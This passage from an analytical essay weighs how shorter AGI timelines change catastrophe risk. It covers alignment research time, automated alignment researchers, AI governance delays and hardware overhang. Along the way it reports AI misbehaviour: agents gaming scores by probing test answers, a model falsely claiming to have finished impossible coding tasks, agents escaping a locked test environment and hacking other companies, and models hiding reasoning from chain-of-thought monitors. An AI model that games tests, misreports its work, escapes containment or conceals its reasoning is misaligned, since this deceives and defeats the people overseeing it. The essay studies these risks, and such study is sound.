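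Soares thinks that many researchers can study how AI systems behave fairly independently and at the same time, while a theory of how minds pursue goals has to be developed in sequence, each step building on the last. He compares developing such a theory to developing general relativity, which he doubts anyone could have produced without years of concentrated thought. Sometimes a field also has to wait for younger researchers, who learn its flawed theories and then move beyond them. If alignment needs three rounds of this, five years won't be enough, however many people work on it.

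One commenter objected that these examples all come from mathematics and theory, and that adding people does speed up engineering, as it does in wartime. Another replied that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody can say even in principle what a solution would involve. The record since 2022 supports the first commenter on current models, because the improvements Leike describes came from ordinary experimental work. It provides little evidence about the problems that Hubinger thinks are still ahead.

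Commenters also asked whether building AGI has slow, serial parts of its own. If larger training runs and steady engineering are enough to build it, as believers in scaling expect, few such parts may remain. Investment could then bring AGI forward by many years while speeding up alignment theory only a little. So forecasters who shortened their timelines because of scaling have a particular reason to doubt that alignment research will keep pace.

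### Which years matter most

The amount of risk that a year of research removes probably varies, although McAleese guesses one percentage point for every year. Researchers tend to make the easiest discoveries first, so each later year may achieve less. If this were the only factor, an earlier AGI would take away only the field's least productive years.

But the field is also growing. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, it had about 300 researchers in 2023, outnumbered roughly 300 to one by those making AI more capable. If a field grows by 20% a year for 20 years, it does 86% of its work in the last ten. If AGI arrived after ten years instead, the field would lose half the time but 86% of the researcher-years. In practice the loss would probably be smaller, because people who expect AGI sooner have more reason to join the field.

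Alignment research also becomes more useful as AGI gets closer. Someone working on alignment 30 years before AGI has to guess what kind of system it will be, and may spend a career on a design that nobody ends up using. Once nearly human-level systems exist, researchers can experiment on something close to AGI. Hubinger wants researchers to get some of this advantage early by building "model organisms", models they deliberately train to have a particular fault so they can study it. Some other work is best done early whatever AGI looks like. For example, a researcher who trains a student now gains a colleague for all the years that remain before AGI.

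It would be a mistake to conclude that an earlier AGI removes the most useful years. Those years are useful because they are close to AGI, so when AGI moves forward they move with it. Suppose that an ordinary year of research is worth one unit and a year with nearly human-level systems is worth five:

| AGI arrives in | Years with nearly human-level systems | Value of the research |
|---|---|---|
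| 20 years | 3 | 17 + 15 = 32 |
| 10 years | 3 | 7 + 15 = 22 |
| 20 years | 1 | 19 + 5 = 24 |
| 10 years | 1 | 9 + 5 = 14 |

If AGI arrives a decade earlier, ten units of alignment research are lost. If the period when AI is nearly human-level lasts one year instead of three, eight units are lost, even if AGI arrives on the original date. The reason for a shorter timeline matters. If a forecaster decides that AGI needs less computing power than they had assumed, the whole schedule may just shift earlier. If they decide that AI will speed up AI research, the most valuable period for alignment research also gets shorter.

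One of Soares's commenters thought the key variable was the time between understanding the basic shape of the systems that will become AGI and the arrival of strong superintelligence. They guessed that each doubling of this time could be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. Another expected the time to be negative, because people will probably build superintelligence before they understand what it consists of. A third suggested that we may already know the basic shape, namely very large language models trained with human feedback, in which case this period has already begun.

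The same reasoning affects when developers should slow down. For one of its scenarios, *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* recommends accepting some risk of losing control of AI at earlier stages so that developers have more time, when AI is nearly at human level, to make sure they can safely hand research over to AI systems.

### Would developers wait?

Less time for alignment research raises the risk only if developers would build AGI before alignment is solved. In Daniel Filan's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that developers would hold back a system if everyone agreed it wasn't aligned enough. He was more worried about a system that is probably safe but that a few experts still doubt. In his example, holding it back costs the company a billion dollars a week, and each new round of tests is inconclusive. The assumption that developers won't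 wait is therefore most plausible when nobody can measure alignment well, which is more likely if researchers have less time to develop good measurements.

How long developers wait could matter as much as when AGI first becomes possible. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much time they would provide for safety work. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years, and a lead secured by the US government one to three. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months. In the weakest of the four plans, a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, Greenblatt thinks the existential risk from misalignment could be as low as 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. He also thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard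 people try, so time is not the only reason the risk differs between these plans.

### OpenAI's four-year plan

AI systems might do the alignment research that people don't have time for. A developer can run thousands of copies at once, and if each copy also works faster than a person, even research whose steps must be done in order could take fewer years. OpenAI based a plan on this idea in July 2023 and set itself a deadline.

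OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade, and aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning it within four years. A new "Superalignment" team under Sutskever and Leike would build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, check that people could trust it, and then use large amounts of computing power to have it work out how to align its successors. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far.

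Leike told Filan that the team chose four years because the goal seemed achievable in that time and because a solution would still be useful if AI advanced very fast. Working backwards from mid-2027, he said the team should have a good idea by mid-2025 of which techniques would make an automated researcher trustworthy, and should have mostly finished building it by mid-2026, leaving a year for the rest.

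The deadline was partly flexible. Leike's team had tried to use GPT-4 for alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough. If models stayed that weak, the automated researcher would be late, but superintelligence would be late too, so the delay would do the plan little harm. The plan was at much greater risk if models became capable on schedule but the methods for checking them weren't ready. Leike said that in this case the team would have to tell the public it had missed its goal, and perhaps look for a way to get more time.

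The plan broke down with three years left. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team less than a year after announcing it. Fortune (2024) reported that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it never got the computing power OpenAI had promised. A forecaster who estimates preparation only by counting the years until AGI would miss this kind of failure.

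### Automation speeds up both sides

The AI systems that could help with alignment could also make AI more capable sooner, leaving less time for alignment research. METR's finding that AI abilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before suggests that this has started. If AI advances as far in one year as it used to in two, the yearly output of alignment research has to double to get as much done before AI reaches each new level of ability.

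Leike argued in 2023 that alignment research would gain more from automation than capabilities research would, because far fewer people work on it. Whether this is right depends on how automation works. Suppose 90,000 people work on making AI more capable and 300 work on alignment, a ratio of 300 to one. If each side gains 100,000 AI workers, the ratio falls to about two to one. If AI instead makes every existing researcher ten times as productive, the ratio doesn't change. The outcome then depends mainly on how companies divide their computing power, and the Superalignment team got a poor share.

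Running more copies also has limits. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the pace of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the labour or the means of dividing it up and combining the results. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents loosens this limit. The limit also applies to research on making AI more capable, so it may slow progress towards superintelligence as well as the work on aligning it.

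A more serious difficulty is that alignment research is harder to check than capabilities research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that someone trying to make a model more capable can test it, change the training and test it again. But nobody can safely put a superintelligent system in charge of something important just to see whether it misbehaves, so alignment researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies. Bowkis and colleagues fear that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive anyone.

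One problem is that mistakes can be correlated. If three tests each miss a dangerous model one time in ten and their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. But if copies of the same AI system designed the tests and left the same gap in each, all three could miss it nearly one time in ten. An AI system that learns from human approval will also tend to make the mistakes that human reviewers don't notice. Current models sometimes misreport their work, too. Bowkis and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible coding task in 29% of attempts.

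In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith is more hopeful, because some alignment research is easy to check through experiments or formal proofs. AI systems could do much of that work first, and the results could help people automate the rest safely. One commenter on the essay argued that capabilities research might be easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment. Revenue gives developers a fairly objective measure of how capable their systems are, and they can recover from a failed experiment, whereas an alignment failure could be permanent.

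### What automated researchers have done so far

AI was already doing much of the routine work of alignment research by the end of 2025. Leike reports that Claude was writing almost all of the research code at Anthropic and reading most of the transcripts of model behaviour. In an informal poll, the company's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This implies the tools made a team about 11 to 33% more productive, which is useful but wouldn't make up for losing several years of research.

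Results from 2026 are much stronger. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. This resembles the problem of people supervising superintelligence. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 if it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

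The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems. But when the researchers tried another of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. Some found the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. Having a single score to raise let the agents work quickly, but it also gave them a way to cheat.

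*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers a wider range of problems. Its AI agents looked for ways to train small models out of ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests. For all ten, the leading method reduced the misbehaviour on a test that the agents hadn't seen. The methods the researchers selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

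For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents had an advantage because they could test and revise about 150 methods, while the people could not revise theirs. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Agents cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 that the human researchers received, so a developer can afford to have them try many ideas that fail.

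The plan to have each generation of AI align the next depends on weaker models correcting stronger ones, which the agents did to a limited extent. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours working on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The researchers didn't check whether the improvement would last through a lot of further training on other tasks. A monitoring system caught cheating in 2.4% of the agents' runs, but it relied on agents revealing their intentions in their written reasoning, which future models may not do.

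Chen and colleagues deliberately chose faults that public tests can already measure. Leike originally planned to have an automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. By that summer, agents were very good at problems with a score, but Leike had reported in January that Anthropic made little progress during 2025 on training models for hard tasks without a clear measure of success. He thought researchers could get around some of this by turning vague problems into measurable ones, and warned that faster AI progress might not leave much time to align superintelligence. Hubinger also wants to automate the work, but he thinks people should start on the hardest parts themselves now. If developers are racing one another at the end, an automated researcher may not have time to finish.

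## Why would less time for governance raise the risk?

Developers are less likely to race one another if someone can make them all wait. Nobody yet has a reliable way to do that, and creating one would require laws, institutions and international agreements, most of which take years to put in place. Besides the lost time for alignment research, a forecaster who moves AGI from 2050 to 2032 therefore has a second reason to raise their estimate of the chance that AGI leads to catastrophe if it arrives that early.

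### What governments would need

Without a law, a regulator usually can't demand information from a developer or stop a training run, and laws are slow to pass. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from a toy to something that transforms the world.

A law that requires developers to keep risks acceptable achieves little until experts agree how to measure those risks. Standards bodies work by consensus, so they can't agree on a test for deception until researchers invent one that works. Outside testers need access to the models and to the company's records. Regulators need staff who can tell a good safety argument from a bad one, and AI companies want to hire the same people.

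Agreements between states can take longer still, because each side wants a way to check that the other is complying. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, 23 years after the first atomic bombs.

Much of this work has to happen in order, like the serial research that Soares describes. A new agency can't hire anyone until a law creates it, and it can't enforce a standard that nobody has written.

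### How a gap becomes dangerous

Without an enforceable rule, a developer that slows down may lose to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies might both prefer that neither rushed. But a company can win the market by rushing if its rival waits, and will lose it by waiting if its rival rushes, so each has a reason to rush whatever the other does.

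Warning signs may also go unanswered. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had to pause its training. Amodei later urged every leading developer to act as if the incident had happened to them, but he couldn't make them.

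Stopping a dangerous training run requires several steps to all succeed. Suppose outside testers have an 80% chance of noticing the danger, the regulator has an 80% chance of acting in time once they do, and the company has an 80% chance of obeying. The chance of stopping the run is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. If the regulator has no legal power to act, then however good the testers are, there is almost no chance of stopping the run unless the company chooses to stop.

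The risk of catastrophe given AGI may fall in steps, with a large drop when the last missing piece of governance is in place. AGI arriving two years early could raise the risk only slightly if legislators would have spent those years arguing over a draft, but by much more if the regulator would have started work in the second year.

### How long the EU AI Act took

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, less than a year after GPT-3 came out. The proposal mostly sorted AI systems by their intended use, such as hiring or policing. This approach suited software built for one job, but ChatGPT could do many. After its release in November 2022, lawmakers added duties for developers of general-purpose models. The EU adopted the Act in June 2024, and it came into force on August 1.

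Lawmakers have since postponed part of it. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the Commission proposed the change in November 2025 and that the resulting regulation is dated July 8, 2026. It came into force on July 27, six days before the duties for high-risk systems were due to start. According to the trade body Leaseurope, these duties now start in December 2027 for standalone systems and in August 2028 for AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines first.

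| Date | Event | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | – |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 1 year 7 months |
| August 2024 | The Act comes into force | 3 years 3 months |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 4 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | Duties for standalone high-risk systems begin | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products begin | 7 years 3 months |

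The EU has also added to the Act. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, lists two new bans that took effect on December 2, 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

The postponement probably has little effect on the risk of existential catastrophe. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the standalone systems include AI for hiring, education, credit checks and law enforcement. The duties for general-purpose models matter more for AGI, and those took just over four years to come into effect.

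Timelines shortened much faster than that. Between 2020 and 2022, while the EU was still negotiating, Cotra's median for transformative AI moved from about 2050 to 2040, which cut the time left from 30 years to 18. Crox's 2025 corrections to Davidson's model moved its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030, which is less than two years after the last of the Act's duties are due to begin.

At the EU's pace, a law proposed today would come into force in early 2030 and take full effect in early 2034. On Cotra's newer median, AI research would stop needing people around that time.

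The EU can move faster when it wants to. The postponement took effect eight months after it was proposed, though agreeing to delay duties is much easier than agreeing on what they should be.

### Which date should governments plan for?

Some people who worry about AGI argue that governments should aim to be ready by the date when there is a 10% chance that AGI has arrived, rather than by the median date. A government that is ready on the median date has a 50% chance of being too late.

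Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, but he gives it a 10% chance of arriving by about 2029, the early end of his 80% range. A government would have 12 years to prepare if it planned for the median, but only three if it planned for the earlier date.

Suppose that AGI is certain to arrive eventually, and that being unprepared when it does adds ten percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. If a government is ready by the median arrival date, there is a 50% chance that AGI arrives first, which leaves five points of extra risk. If it is ready by the date at which that chance is only 10%, one point is left. Hurrying therefore removes four points of risk, and the government should hurry if the downsides are smaller than that.

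Regulating early could have large drawbacks. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 it was still unclear what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so an early law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often can't predict a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. A government may not be able to finish everything in three years, but it could start with powers that would be useful whatever AGI looks like, such as the power to inspect a developer's systems, while working on the slower parts.

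The right threshold isn't 10% for everyone. It should be lower if being late would be disastrous and preparing takes few resources, and higher if hasty rules would do a lot of harm. But a change in the median can understate how much more urgent preparation has become. When Cotra revised her forecast in 2022, her median moved ten years earlier, while the date by which she gave a 15% chance moved only six, from 2036 to 2030. That six-year shift halved the time left, from 16 years in 2020 to eight in 2022.

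### Do governments act faster when they can see the danger?

Governments might have achieved little in many of the years that a shorter timeline removes, though the governance-time argument assumes they would have used each one to prepare. Amodei writes that when AI looked like just another consumer app, it was hard to convince most policymakers that they needed to do much about it. He thinks this changed in 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that AI could pose serious cybersecurity risks. If governments respond mainly to visible danger, a short timeline can make them start sooner, and they might be almost as well prepared for AGI in 2032 as they would be for AGI in 2050.

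Governments can respond to the first clear danger from AI only if it appears long enough before AGI. They may have a decade if AI improves slowly, but only a year or two if AI starts to speed up its own development. With less time they would try harder, but they would still have to pass laws, hire staff and negotiate with other countries.

A week after OpenAI disclosed the hacking incident, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research and that society might need "the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to control the pace of automated AI development.

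Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the employees wanted to prepare a way of slowing down before anyone needed it. They weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz quotes a count from the evening of its release that put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's employees and 3% of OpenAI's.

Soares thought the letter understated the danger. He doubted that human security measures would work against AI that was rapidly improving itself, or that oversight would solve the problem. If he is right, governments may gain little from extra years of testing and supervision, and would need the power to stop development.

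Companies and state politicians responded quickly. In early September the New York State Assembly (2026) posted a letter in which the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called recent AI behaviour a "warning shot" and urged developers to coordinate their pace. On September 12, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had backed a slower pace.

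The federal government moved more slowly. Developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports no new laws and no real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's essay. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) describes a new Congress that is keen to regulate AI but may face a veto from a president who prefers light regulation.

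So far, visible danger has made people in AI companies much more willing to accept limits, but it has not led to a federal law imposing them. Eleven weeks is too little time to judge how a legislature will respond.

### A wait of 60 to 90 days

On November 30 Amodei proposed such a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. A developer that trained a model significantly more capable than earlier ones would also have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait.

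In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait for each new generation of AI would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delays add up across generations, but during each wait researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

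Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, got similar results. The paper estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five. Lifland assumed, generously, that the rule would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. These estimates and the earlier ones come from the same family of models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent.

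Acting on its own, Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait and has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait throughout takeoff would postpone the two milestones by about two and four weeks, but the training delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) dismissed the 14-day offer as hopelessly inadequate.

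In September Amodei had written that even "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. On McAleese's guess that each year of research cuts the risk by one percentage point, four months would cut it by about a third of a point. If Amodei is right, the risk is falling much faster than that, and four months would cut it by considerably more. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown, because the US doesn't have a long enough lead over China to wait that long alone.

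### The objections

According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, had already asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. The employees had given an answer in July: competition puts each company under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic's measures suggest that both sides have a point, because the company offered 14 days without a law but asked the government to impose at least 60 on everyone.

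Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the many businesses building small custom models can't. But according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, the plan would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Exempting everyone else also has a drawback, because safety advocates, as VandeHei and Allen note, also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

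Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also distrusts a plan from a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. But he reaches almost the opposite conclusion to Sacks. He thinks regulation can change companies' incentives, and that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. A company that benefits from a rule may still be right that the rule would reduce the risk, but its support is weak evidence that the rule is strict enough.

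### What the extra time is for

Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He thinks extra time is far more valuable now. Parekh reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. That gives the company a way to use a delay, but governments would need their own plan. Regulators could better prepare themselves by hiring and testing during the delay, but only enforcing it would mostly postpone the problem.

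The estimates of four or five months are for how much later powerful AI would arrive, and they don't show how much safer it would be. Amodei opposes a full pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. A delay that changed who built it first could affect the risk as much as the extra months of preparation.

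## Can an early arrival be safer than a late one?

Extra years for alignment research and governance should make AGI safer, but they also change how many chips exist, who can afford them and which methods developers use. If those changes are dangerous enough, r(t) could be flat or slope upwards, and a shorter timeline would be no reason to raise an estimate of conditional risk.

### Computing power left waiting

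In February 2023, Altman made a case for reaching AGI soon in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff. A slow takeoff would let researchers learn from each system before building a stronger one, and would give governments time to respond. Altman thought an early start made a slow takeoff more likely because there would be less of a hardware overhang. An overhang is a buildup of unused computing power that could let AI advance abruptly once methods or rules allow.

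Suppose only one missing idea prevents AGI, and a company that found it today could afford to run 1,000 copies. If a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed in 2020, a company that found the idea ten years later could run 16,000 copies for the same money. In that case, the world would go from no AGI to a very large AGI workforce almost at once.

This argument only works if a delay would let unused computing power build up. If AGI is late because it needs more computing power than anyone can yet afford, developers will already be using all the chips they can get when it arrives, so there will be no surplus. A ban on large training runs is the clearest case where a surplus would build up, because chips and algorithms can keep improving until the ban ends.

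If AGI arrives early, takeoff would also have to be much slower to make up for the lost years. In the earlier illustration, a year of alignment research with nearly human-level systems was worth five ordinary years. At that rate, if AGI arrives in 20 years and systems are nearly human-level for only the last year, researchers get the equivalent of 24 ordinary years. If AGI arrives in ten years, the nearly human-level period has to last more than three and a half years to beat that.

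Yudkowsky and Soares call the overhang argument "pretty bad" in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect intelligence to have thresholds, so an AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power might still be smart enough to invent better algorithms and chips, and soon there could be a thousand AIs thinking far faster than people. They see plenty of room for efficiency gains, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. They also point out that if training takes much more computing power than running the finished system, developers will have a large surplus as soon as training ends, however early that is.

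*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* also suggests that hurrying could backfire. In this model, the largest overhang is in software, meaning the gains still available from running better algorithms on existing chips. This is also the overhang that AI uses up fastest. Raising investment makes takeoff significantly faster if investment hasn't reached its ceiling when takeoff begins, which is more likely on a short timeline. If investment has already reached its ceiling, having raised it earlier doesn't change the maximum speed.

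A pause can also gain time even if it creates an overhang. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that this happens whenever superintelligence would otherwise have arrived before the pause ended. If there is a 40% chance of that during a five-year pause, the pause has a 40% chance of giving the world extra time, even if AI catches up immediately afterwards. The pause increases risk overall only if the overhang makes the eventual jump dangerous enough to outweigh that gain.

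### The build-out of chips

After the 2023 essay, reports emerged that Altman was seeking enormous sums to expand the world's supply of chips. Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* called this hard to reconcile with concern about an overhang, because cheaper computing power speeds up AI without necessarily helping anyone understand it. Yudkowsky and Soares call the overhang argument an excuse, and they think Altman showed it was one by rushing to build much more hardware.

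Altman's behaviour is evidence of how much he believed his argument, but the argument could be right even if he didn't act on it. The build-out does weaken his case for hurrying, which relied on reaching AGI while chips were still scarce. But it could strengthen the case against a pause. Chips that developers use as soon as they get them aren't an overhang, but they could become one if governments banned large training runs. The more chips there are, the bigger the jump in AI capabilities could be when the ban ended.

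OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), now gives a different reason for speed in *An Alien Mind*. He says the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that people need them to defend against other AI, for example by securing critical computer systems before attackers break in. But he also thinks no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

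### Does a late AGI mean a slow takeoff?

The research organization Forethought reaches the opposite conclusion from Altman about takeoff. Its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares worlds where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and predicts a slower takeoff in the later worlds. AI could speed up its own progress by improving software, designing better chips or producing more of them. Software improves fastest and AI will probably automate that work first, so an early takeoff would come mostly from software improvements. Also, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, AGI will come later and take longer to improve itself.

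Forethought expects a slow takeoff to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because the best defences rely on weaker, trusted models to monitor and train stronger ones. Those defences work less well if the stronger model is far ahead of the weaker one.

Altman and Forethought can both be right. Altman's argument is about what would happen if people held AI back, while Forethought's is partly about what we could infer from a late arrival. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2045, progress has probably been harder than expected, and takeoff will probably be slower as a result. But a government that bans training until 2045 doesn't make the remaining problems harder, so it shouldn't expect the same slow takeoff.

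An estimate of r(2045) should include both kinds of evidence, weighted by how likely each reason for the delay is. If a forecaster moves their AGI forecast from 2045 to 2030 because AI seems easier to improve than they thought, they should also expect a faster takeoff. This could raise their estimate of conditional risk even if alignment research needed no more time.

### Who would build it?

An early AGI would probably come from one of a few rich companies. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese worries that hardware will later become cheap enough for many others to build AGI, and in the worst case for anyone to build superintelligence on a personal computer. Small teams may have no money for safety staff, inspectors may not notice them, and a larger number of competitors will find it harder to agree to slow down.

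Suppose each developer has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes one is about 14% with three developers and about 40% with ten. The real difference could be larger if more competition makes each developer less careful, or smaller if the first aligned superintelligence stops the others.

The people in charge may also care less about safety if AGI arrives later. Forethought notes that many people in AI safety work at or with the leading companies. They would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one. One author gives the US a 95% chance of beating China to AGI in the 2027 scenario, 80% in the 2035 scenario and 50% in the 2045 scenario.

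Having few developers hasn't prevented a race so far. Bostrom estimates that the leader is a few months ahead, which is all the time it could spend on safety without falling behind. Still, the four biggest developers probably found it easier to back a slower pace in September 2026 than 40 would have. *An illustrative model of backfire risks*, however, suggests that a large open-source community with very capable models might reduce existential risk by slowing takeoff.

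McAleese suggests limiting the number of developers by slowing hardware progress instead of hurrying, so that only large and visible organizations can afford to build superintelligence when it first becomes possible. This wouldn't take time away from alignment research, though chipmakers have a strong incentive to resist it.

### Familiar methods

If AGI arrives within a few years, it will probably resemble today's models, so more of today's alignment research should apply to it. Today's methods of building AI may also be unusually safe, which Forethought considers the most convincing reason to think that a short timeline could lower the risk of an AI takeover. Language models learn a lot about human values from human writing, which makes it easier to train them to act on those values. That training would be much harder with an AI that learned from scratch by playing strategy games such as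 StarCraft.

Suppose conditional risk is 10% if AGI uses today's methods and 20% if it uses unfamiliar ones. If an early AGI has a 90% chance of using today's methods, its risk is 11%. If an AGI that comes 20 years later has only a 40% chance of using them, its risk is 16%. The later AGI would be safer only if those 20 years cut the risk by more than five percentage points, or about a quarter of a point per year. McAleese's guess of one point per year is well above that, but a forecaster who thinks alignment research is nearly useless should prefer the early date.

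Even familiar methods may become harder to study. OpenAI checks how its models generalize mainly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. Pachocki reports that this is becoming less reliable. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, which could teach them to hide things. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but warns that alignment may not improve as fast as intelligence.

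The methods may not stay familiar for long on a short timeline, either. If AGI comes early because AI has automated AI research, the automated research may soon find methods that no person has studied. The superintelligence that follows could then be something other than a language model, even if the first AGI is a recognizable one.

### Dangers that pile up during a delay

Superintelligence could protect people from dangers unrelated to AI, so a delay leaves the world exposed to them for longer. These dangers include state risks, which build up every year, and one-off step risks from other new technologies. According to McAleese, delaying superintelligence by a year reduces total existential risk only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than it raises all the other risks.

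McAleese finds that state risks are comparatively small, adding about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year in total. This figure uses estimates from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*, which puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 per century, and nuclear war and climate change at about one in 1,000 each. If a year of alignment research lowers AI risk by one percentage point, waiting that year removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

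Step risks matter much more. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in 30 from engineered pandemics, one in 30 from unforeseen human-caused dangers, and one in 50 from other human-caused dangers. Together these come to about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI.

If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it might deal with the dangers from other technologies. If it comes last, people have to survive those dangers and then face AI too. With an 8% risk from the other technologies and 10% from AI, the total is about 17%. Waiting would have to reduce the risk from AI to about 2% to keep the total at 10%.

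That seems difficult, but the world would have a long time to do it. Spread evenly over a century, the 8% comes to 0.08 percentage points a year, so waiting still reduces the total risk if a year of alignment research removes more than that. But step risks don't arrive evenly. A five-year delay might add almost nothing, or it might include the year when making a lethal pathogen first becomes easy. McAleese therefore wouldn't wait for centuries, and would prefer to slow down other dangerous technologies along with AI.

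Weaker AI could also make the wait more dangerous than Ord's figures suggest. Forethought thinks the years just before superintelligence could be unusually risky, because AI may help people engineer pandemics before it can help prevent them, and great powers may be more likely to fight. This is a reason to get through those years quickly, but not necessarily to start them sooner.

### How long would Bostrom wait?

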